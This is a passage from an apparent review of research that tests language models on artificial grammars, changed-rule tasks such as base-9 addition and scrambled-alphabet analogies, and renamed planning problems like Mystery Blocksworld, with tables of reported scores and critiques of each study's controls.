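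The cap explains the OpenAI models' results less easily. Their answers peaked at about a tenth of the allowance, on strings of modest length, and got shorter as the problems got harder. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from deriving the string to guessing from features such as its length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and suspect that o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, did the same. A larger allowance alone would probably not have helped, but instructions or settings that made the models continue might have. The scores are therefore not firm evidence of a capability limit.

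Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, varied the class of grammar instead. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states. Context-free languages need a stack, from which the machine removes the most recently added item first. Context-sensitive languages need memory proportional to the input's length, and the top class may need an unlimited amount. Their test, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, and in many of them the model must simulate such a machine and report several facts about the run.

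They report that accuracy falls steadily as the class gets harder, for all 12 models. Their scores do not bear this out.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 23.8% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
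| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, any of 32 tries correct | 13.6% | 46.2% | 64.7% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks, which are among the simpler ones, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the simplest class. Several models did score much lower on context-sensitive tasks than on context-free ones, but each class has so few tasks that one answer can change a score by three points or more.

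The amount of work required is a serious alternative explanation for any remaining drop in accuracy. Dong and colleagues used overlapping string lengths across the classes and report that accuracy fell more between classes than with length inside one class. But strings of equal length can require very different amounts of work. A simple finite automaton reads each letter once. The context-sensitive machine in one of their examples checks for palindromes by moving back and forth between the two ends, so its steps grow roughly with the square of the length. RELIC tests only a single class and still finds that accuracy falls to chance as grammars and strings grow. To isolate the effect of class, an experimenter would have to match the number of steps as well.

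The answer format lowers the scores further, because a task earns credit only if every part of the answer is correct. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of four independent parts right would get all four right only 41% of the time. GPT-5 scored 20.0% under this rule, but on average it got 50.9% of the parts right.

Allowing repeated attempts also raised scores substantially. DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks in a single try and 39.1% when any of 32 tries could count. On context-sensitive tasks, the increase was from 9.1% to 44.4%. A user without an answer key could not tell which attempts were right, and taking the most common of the 32 answers solved only 17.4% of all tasks. Still, the model could produce correct solutions to far more tasks than a single try suggested. Dong and colleagues describe the obstacle as one of efficiency rather than an absolute limit.

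The newest models in these prompt-based experiments, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, date from 2025, so the results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. The old scores may no longer hold, since turning on reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors on Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles.

### Training compared with examples in the prompt

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching the same language to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They either put strings from the language in the prompt or used them for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The prompt contained only strings, so there was no instruction for a model to misread.

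The researchers tested what a model had learned by checking whether it gave legal strings a higher probability than illegal ones made by changing, adding or deleting a single symbol. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen legal string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen illegal one, so guessing gives 0.5. No model had to say "yes" or "no", so a reluctance like o3-mini's could not affect the result.

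With enough strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Learning from the prompt varied much more. With up to 32 strings, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 family 0.59. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of strings. This advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules after the learning phase, and both methods worked well only for the language closest to the original.

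The choice of symbols also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars in digits, in Latin letters and in tokens that models rarely encounter in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing the symbols affected learning from the prompt more than changing the grammar did, and the rare tokens gave the worst results. Changing the symbols affected fine-tuning much less. Someone who tested this model only with rare tokens in the prompt could easily have blamed the grammar for poor results caused by the unfamiliar symbols.

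### Controls kept and dropped

These experiments kept some of the controls that psychologists had developed for people. Testing many random machines works much like a crossover design, because a general bias toward certain strings tends to cancel out. Ghosh and colleagues' illegal strings are close to legal ones, whereas RELIC's are random sequences, which are easier to reject. Petty and colleagues' software can also generate near misses, but they left these out because the models were already performing poorly.

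Most studies of language models don't match test items for chunk strength. A single random edit will often create a chunk that never occurs in the language, so a model that has learned only which chunks are familiar may do well even on the stricter test. Gupta and colleagues come closest to addressing this, because their n-gram programs measure how well chunks alone can predict the right answers.

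Ghosh and colleagues' change of alphabet is not a transfer test either, because their models learned and took the test in the same symbols.

Only Ma and Xu compared their models directly with human results, but the conditions differed. In the letter-string experiment, people saw 480 strings and the models saw 120. People then answered multiple-choice questions about the grammar, while the models had to produce the answers themselves.

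### "Impossible" languages

Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could acquire, and therefore reveal nothing about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by training GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, from scratch on altered English, five times for each language.

Some of the languages shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. A third group moved the marking on verbs. In the control language, the plural marker P comes right after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In the altered version, it comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P". Linguists generally hold that no human language has a rule based on counting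 words.

GPT-2 learned the control languages more efficiently. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each step, fell faster and further for unaltered English than for the shuffled versions. The random shuffle was hardest to learn, followed by the fixed ones. GPT-2 also gave misplaced verb markers a higher probability when the rule involved counting, a sign that it had learned that rule less well.

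The random shuffle is weak evidence because it destroys word order, leaving no order to learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection and adds that models learn many other impossible languages as well as they learn real ones. The fixed shuffles are a fairer comparison. Each is a reversible rearrangement, so it leaves the total unpredictability of a sentence unchanged, and an ideal learner with unlimited data would reach the same perplexity as on English. GPT-2's difficulty with them must therefore come from how it learns. One likely reason is that shuffling separates words that help predict each other, which are usually close together in real languages.

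Hunter's reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), points out a different problem with the counting rule: the study never compares it with a rule based on phrases. The altered marker's position depends on counting, but the marker is also further from the verb than in the control. A rule that put P after the whole object would produce the same example sentence, because "his very messy bookshelf" has four words. The two rules would put P in different places if the object were longer or shorter. If GPT-2 learned the phrase rule more easily than the counting rule at similar distances, that would be much better evidence of a human-like preference.

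Later work has not settled the dispute. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small reached a loss, or average prediction error, of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed text, but each figure comes from a single training run. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) builds on Kallini and colleagues' method and concludes the opposite, that models fail to distinguish possible from impossible languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary.

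Model size may also matter. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (November 2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues revisited the shuffled, reversed and marker-moving languages and concluded that large models master them. If they are right, GPT-2 small struggled because of its size and training, and its results are a poor guide to what larger models can learn.

A cleaner design changes one feature of a language at a time. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, built 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order, trained small models on short sentences and tested them on longer ones. The models tended to handle the longer sentences better when the word order was one common among human languages. This advantage was less clear when the test sentences were as short as the training ones, so a test using only short sentences could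 have missed it.

It is also uncertain whether people find impossible languages harder to learn. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors include some of Kallini's co-authors, reports that people in a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Those who hold that such languages are biologically special rely instead on evidence that people process them with different parts of the brain. If people can learn impossible languages in the laboratory, a model that learns one in a similar task has not done anything that people cannot do.

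## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A test built on an invented grammar doesn't separate how well a model learns the grammar from how well it uses it. Wu and colleagues avoided much of that problem by starting with tasks that language models already did well. They changed one assumption behind each task (part of the "world" w in f(x, w)) and kept the method of solving it the same.

Addition, for example, can be done in base 9 instead of base 10. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so "10" means nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9.

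| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand column, 7 + 2 | Nine: write 9 | Nine: write 0 and carry 1 |
| Left-hand column, 2 + 6 | Eight: write 8 | Eight and the carried 1 make nine: write 0 and carry 1 |
| Left over | Nothing | Write the carried 1 |
| Answer | 89 | 100 |

Anyone who understands carrying can add in base 9 by carrying at nine instead of ten. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general method of adding should score about the same in base 9 as in base 10, while a model whose method works only in base 10 should score lower in base 9.

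### Eleven tasks and four models

In 2023 they tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. They ran most tasks twice, once asking for the answer and once adding "Let's think step by step." The table gives GPT-4's scores with that sentence, except on the program-writing task, where they didn't use it. Where a score is a range, it covers several altered versions of the task.

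| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Usual score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Write a Python program | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% |
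| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Sensible premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or scrambled directions | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% |
| Draw an object with code | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% |
| Finger guitar chords | Standard tuning | Altered tunings | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% |
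| Name a given note of a famous melody | C major | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Usual rules | One rule inverted | 100.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of every task. In the changed version of chess, knights and bishops swap starting squares, so the common first move of a knight from g1 to f3 is illegal because a bishop stands on g1. Half of the openings were legal, so GPT-4's score of 53.6% is barely better than guessing. PaLM 2 was already at chance on ordinary chess, with 48.5%, so its score had little room to fall. This floor effect makes its chess results useless for this comparison.

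Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can have both general skill and habits tied to the usual conditions, so they did not attribute the results to reciting alone. Most scores on the changed tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the changed one too.

### Whether the models understood the new rule

In the comprehension check for base 9, the models had to say which number comes after a given one. Half of the 200 given numbers ended in 8, such as 18, where the next number is 20. The other half ended in 0, such as 20, where the next number is 21.

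| | Check in base 9 | Addition in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude 1.3 | 47.5% | 0.9% |

Some answers on this check are the same in base 9 and base 10 (the number after 20 is 21 in both), so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would have scored 50%. PaLM 2 and Claude both scored close to this. Their failure at base-9 addition therefore shows little about whether they could add, because they may have been using base 10 throughout.

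GPT-4's 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because if all 20 of its mistakes were on numbers ending in 8, it got only 80% of those right. Even at that rate, it would get two carries in a row right about 64% of the time, well above its 38.6% in addition. Misunderstanding probably explains some of GPT-4's errors, but not most.

For the Python tasks, the check used short expressions such as `"qrstu"[4]`, which gives "u" when positions are counted from 0, as usual in Python, and "t" when they are counted from 1. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 answered 90.9% of these correctly under the new rule of counting from 1. GPT-3.5 answered only 25.9% correctly under that rule, compared with 94.1% under the usual one.

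### Whether the new version was harder

A lower score in base 9 is evidence of a narrow method only if base-9 addition is not harder in itself. Wu and colleagues accept that it could be harder, because its sums have more digits on average, as 100 does here. They also accept that base 11 could be harder, because it has an extra digit to learn.

The scores in other bases count against this explanation, at least for GPT-4. Sums are even longer in base 8, yet GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. The gap was wider when it answered without working step by step, at 82.3% and 23.4%. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so familiarity fits these results better than difficulty does.

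The base-9 and base-10 sums also differed in difficulty. The base-9 set left out sums that have the same answer in base 10, such as 12 + 34, so every sum in it required a carry, while the base-10 set included some that didn't. This hardly matters for GPT-4, which got all 1,000 base-10 sums right without step-by-step prompting, including those with carries.

Changing the rules can also make a task harder by adding a step to how it is solved. Musicians asked for a note in an unusual key often recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues observe that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign of a method tied to the usual key. They may be right, but a model that makes a mistake while shifting the note still has a way of solving the problem.

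*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar detour in arithmetic, breaking a base-8 sum into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the total back. In base 7, for example, 66 and 50 become 48 and 35, which add up to 83, and 83 converts back to 146. Carrying at seven instead of ten would give the same answer without any conversions.

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 48.1%, and adding sixteen raised it to 88.4%. GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10, so sixteen examples removed about four-fifths of the original gap. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off, but 38.6% was not a capability limit, because a better prompt more than doubled the score.

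### Reasoning models and unfamiliar bases

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave much longer calculations to eight open reasoning models: four small versions of DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, and made 32 attempts at each problem.

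All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four combinations, and on average 40% of those problems went unsolved in all 32 attempts. The 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model failed on only 6% of them when the numbers had three digits but on 74% when they had four. The amount of work seems to explain this sudden jump in failures better than a lack of understanding of base 7, which should have made the model fail on the shorter problems too.

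Counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct is generous. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion weights, got only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, but solved 98% at least once. A lucky guess is unlikely with hundreds of possible sums, so the model could evidently do these additions, though very unreliably.

Some later studies use "counterfactual" in another sense, for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B predicted the effects of a direct change to a program almost perfectly, but scored under 50% when they first had to infer something unstated from what the program had done. The low scores came from tasks that required this extra inference, so they aren't evidence that these models fail when the rules of a task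 change.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The best-documented dispute about changed rules concerns letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. The solver sees one string turn into another and has to change a new string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people turn i j k l into i j k m.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without direct training.

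Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that similar puzzles may have been in GPT-3's training data. They scrambled the alphabet and put the new order at the top of each problem. The new order began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a.

One puzzle uses a reordered alphabet in which b comes two places after k, and a comes two places after r. The solver sees x y l k become x y l b and has to change t n j r in the same way, so the expected answer is t n j a. Other answers can also be informative.

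| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| t n j a | Move two places along the new alphabet |
| t n j q | Move only one place along it |
| t n j t | Move two places along the ordinary alphabet |
| t n j b | Replace the last letter with b |

The last answer follows a consistent rule, but not the one most people choose. Exact-match scoring gives it the same score as a nonsensical answer.

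GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six puzzle types, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3 did better at removing a doubled letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a letter that isn't already in the string. But Hodel and West changed both the alphabet and the length of the step, and GPT-3 also did poorly with the longer step in the ordinary alphabet.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used only one-letter steps and moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet. They also wrote some puzzles in an invented alphabet of symbols. Across all versions, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. As more letters moved, people's scores stayed roughly level while the models' scores fell. The models scored lower still on the symbol puzzles.

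### Analogy or counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet adds a different task. They argued that to solve the puzzle above, a model has to turn letters into positions, so that 1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 6 and 9 10 11 12 becomes 9 10 11 14. Language models were known to count badly, so a model could identify the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

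They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 used the code to look up positions, without being told to, and its accuracy was about the same as people's. Without code it did significantly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation, because the code supplied only the positions and the model had to work out the rest.

The comparison is weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions differed in more than the use of code. In the version with code, the model could also reason at length in writing, while the prompt for the other version asked for only the answer. Either difference could have raised the score. The researchers also graded only 120 answers from the version with code, against 600 from the version without. A third version, with written reasoning but no code, would have helped separate the effect of code from the effect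 of written reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the counting explanation. Finding the letter after r doesn't require knowing that r is the twelfth letter. Their comprehension checks partly support them. GPT-4 named the next or previous letter correctly at least 93% of the time in every scrambled alphabet. It could therefore find a letter's neighbour when asked only for that, but it may have found this harder when it also had to work out the rule and had no room to write out its steps.

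The counting explanation fits the results on their second kind of puzzle less well. In these puzzles, the solver fills in a blank in a grid of digits that follow a pattern. Moving the blank from the last cell to a random one lowered GPT-4's score from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's score rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Yet when asked where the blank was, GPT-4 located it correctly in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols, which leaves the solution unchanged, made almost no difference to GPT-4's score or people's. The usual layout may have been so much easier for GPT-4 because it was trained to continue text, and when the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text.

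Both sides have a point, because GPT-4 could solve these analogies with suitable help, but its unaided success on the ordinary versions did not carry over to modest variations. They disagree partly about what counts as "analogical reasoning".

### What the human comparisons add

Hodel and West tested people to confirm that their puzzles were reasonable, not to set a pass mark. This seems the right use, because the human score varies a lot with the group and the puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the simple original puzzles than the students in the 2023 study had. When Lewis and Mitchell added one further complication to each puzzle, such as reversing the target string, people's average fell to 36%, close to GPT-3's 33%. Webb and colleagues found that a two-letter step was harder than a one-letter step for both people and GPT-4.

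Still, the extra work is evidently small for people. Scrambling the alphabet by itself did little to hurt the performance of adults, who could look at the new order as they worked. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that children also easily applied what they knew to unfamiliar domains.

People and models also tended to make different mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's tests. There, 39% of people's wrong answers followed an alternative rule, as t n j b does above, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. In the tests by Webb and colleagues, however, 46% of GPT-4's wrong answers followed an alternative rule.

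Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, returned to the scrambled alphabet with newer models and 1,200 puzzles.

| Model | One-letter step | Two-letter step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

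People scored 51.5% on the two-letter puzzles in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Four of the five models beat that score, GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. A model's average can hide large differences between types of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of the two-letter puzzles about repairing a sequence and about 75% of everything else.

Long and colleagues included no puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so their results cannot show whether scrambling still lowers these models' scores. For GPT-5.4, the drop could be at most one to three points. They also used only one scrambled alphabet. If it was the one from the earlier studies, it had been public since 2023, and some models may have seen it in training. Using a newly scrambled alphabet would rule that out.

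### What a drop can mean

A model may score lower under a changed rule because it relies on a memorised procedure, because the usual rule interferes, because the new version takes more work, or because it misunderstood the instructions. Wrong answers can help distinguish these causes. For 27 + 62 in base 9, an answer of 89 suggests that the model missed or ignored the rule. An answer of 90 suggests that it carried at nine in the right-hand column but used base 10 in the left. An answer of 101 could come from a slip in converting to base 10 and back.

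GPT-4 correctly added two four-digit numbers 83.4% of the time in base 10 but 14.6% of the time in base 9. It is unlikely to have memorised all the base-10 answers, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. It probably memorised a procedure for adding that worked much better in base 10 than in other bases.

Interference is different, because the model may have a method that works under the new rule but fail to stick to it. The clearest case among the eleven tasks involves placing objects in a room. When Wu and colleagues rotated all the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, compared with about 17% expected from random placement. Yet in the same answers, GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly every time. This version was not especially hard, since PaLM 2 scored 91% on it. GPT-4's below-chance score points to a systematic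 error, and the obvious source is the usual compass directions.

GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks. For pairs that involved a moved letter, it named the previous letter correctly 49% of the time when only two letters of the alphabet had moved, and 87% when twenty had. The model may be more likely to answer as if the alphabet were normal when it looks almost normal. The 49% figure comes from only 28 questions, so it is suggestive at best.

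Training a model to reason does not necessarily remove interference. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with 3 and 7 billion weights after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The larger model scored 74.8% on a comparison set but only 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had memorised. The smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on the memorised facts.

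Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people, too, reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the logically correct conclusion. GPT-4's fall from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems with absurd premises is therefore not, by itself, a sign that it couldn't do the logic. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would cope with changed rules if they had enough time, but did not test any people.

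## Renaming the symbols in planning problems and programs

Changing a task's rules can also change how much work the task takes. Renaming the symbols avoids this because it leaves the rules the same. Planning problems suit this design because a computer program can check any proposed plan step by step.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in AI planning. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it from another block. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false.

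*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on these problems and on a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Here is one action in both versions.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up block a | Attack object a |
| Must be true before | Nothing is on a, a is on the table, the hand is empty | Province a, planet a, harmony |
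| Becomes true | The hand is holding a | Pain a |
| Becomes false | Nothing is on a, a is on the table, the hand is empty | Province a, planet a, harmony |

Suppose block b is on block c and the goal is to have c on b. The plan is to unstack b from c, put down b, pick up c and stack c on b. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b.

A classical planner is a program that takes a problem written in a formal language, usually PDDL, and searches for a sequence of permitted actions that reaches the goal. It uses names only as labels, so calling an action "attack" instead of "pick up" makes no difference. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran a planner called Fast Downward on 600 problems, each written in ordinary words, in the Mystery vocabulary and in random strings. It solved all 600 in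 every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each. The renaming therefore left the structure of the problems intact, so if a language model does worse on a renamed version, the reason can't be that the problem has become unsolvable or needs a longer plan.

The technique of renaming symbols is older than language models. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners were general.

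### The early results

Each of the 600 problems had three to five blocks. The table shows how many of them each system solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| | Ordinary words | Mystery words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 329 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

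In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the models had on ordinary Blocksworld probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning. Llama's score fell especially steeply, from 376 to 5, and 376 is high enough to make the comparison meaningful.

The two prompts also differed in how they presented the rules. The ordinary prompt explained them in everyday sentences, while the Mystery prompt listed the facts that each action required and changed. In PDDL, where both versions have the same layout, GPT-4 solved 106 ordinary problems and 3 disguised ones, so the drop doesn't depend on the layout.

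The chosen words could also cause failures unrelated to planning. Google's safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro from answering any of the Mystery problems, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

Telling GPT-4 that the renamed problems were about blocks did not help it much. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a full translation to the prompt, explaining for example that "harmony" meant an empty hand, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in ordinary words. But it had to answer in the Mystery vocabulary, so it may have made mistakes translating back and forth.

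The human comparison provides little evidence about renaming because the 50 participants worked on ordinary Blocksworld, where 39 produced a valid plan. Some of them might also have struggled with renamed symbols such as "province" and "harmony".

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress on the disguised problems. It took about 40 seconds on an ordinary problem, 83 on a Mystery problem and 111 on one with random strings. The failure of every earlier model had depended heavily on how the model was trained and how much it could write before answering.

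### Harder tasks and newer models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test using eight domains, or kinds of problem, from the 2023 planning competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench* (2022), the standard test for language models, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

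Each model received a task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The program VAL then checked the plan, which counted only if every action was permitted and the last one reached the goal. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
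|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The planner Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and came within three tasks of it with random strings. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved some tasks with ordinary names but none with random strings, much like the models of 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 solved none with either, so its scores can't show whether renaming affects it.

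Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks is small enough that luck may account for some of it. In the Transport domain, it solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. Random strings are unlikely to make a task easier, so a difference of about four tasks in one domain may just be luck. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are much too large to attribute to luck.

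A model may also need more reasoning to reach a similar score on renamed tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on these tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a higher limit might have removed some of the remaining gap in scores. Some of the extra length may come from the random strings, which use more tokens than words do. Still, long reasoning seems to be typical of success on disguised problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a small open reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each Mystery problem it solved.

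### Recognising a problem under its new names

Gemini's written reasoning is visible to users, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether the model recognised the renamed domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban as a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every name in it was a random string. It also recognised Blocksworld, Transport (delivering packages) and Floortile (robots painting a floor). It never recognised Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies), Miconic (running an elevator), Rovers (exploring a planet) or Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts).

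Gemini lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in the domains it did not. If it had done well on the renamed tasks only because it recognised them, it should have lost far more in the second group. The table also gives the totals for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the same domains.

| | Four domains Gemini recognised | Four domains it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 to 97 (−7%) | 141 to 134 (−5%) |
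| GPT-5 | 73 to 43 (−41%) | 132 to 109 (−17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 to 12 (−76%) | 107 to 81 (−24%) |

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini can plan without knowing which well-known problem it faces. This seems right, and the 134 tasks it solved in domains it did not recognise are good evidence for it.

Recognition may still have helped Gemini, despite its equal losses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognised, which suggests that renaming does more damage there. Gemini might have suffered similar losses if it had not worked out what the problems were. The totals also fit another explanation, that Gemini is better than the other two models at handling random strings in difficult domains.

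The evidence of recognition is also incomplete, because a model can follow a familiar strategy without naming the problem it comes from. Gemini didn't name Miconic, but this doesn't prove that nothing in the task was familiar.

Even if Gemini recognised the domain, it still had to find a plan for each task, because the tasks were new. It could have remembered a general method. In Blocksworld it often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which is a well-known way to solve any such problem. But someone who knows this method and applies it correctly to hundreds of blocks is planning. The possibility of recognition is a more serious objection to the claim that a model can work out an unfamiliar system from its rules alone.

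### Renaming a few names at a time

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a much larger effect than the one on Gemini, though their problems were much easier. They gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, 40 Blocksworld problems, each solvable in ten steps or fewer. They then replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones.

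| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
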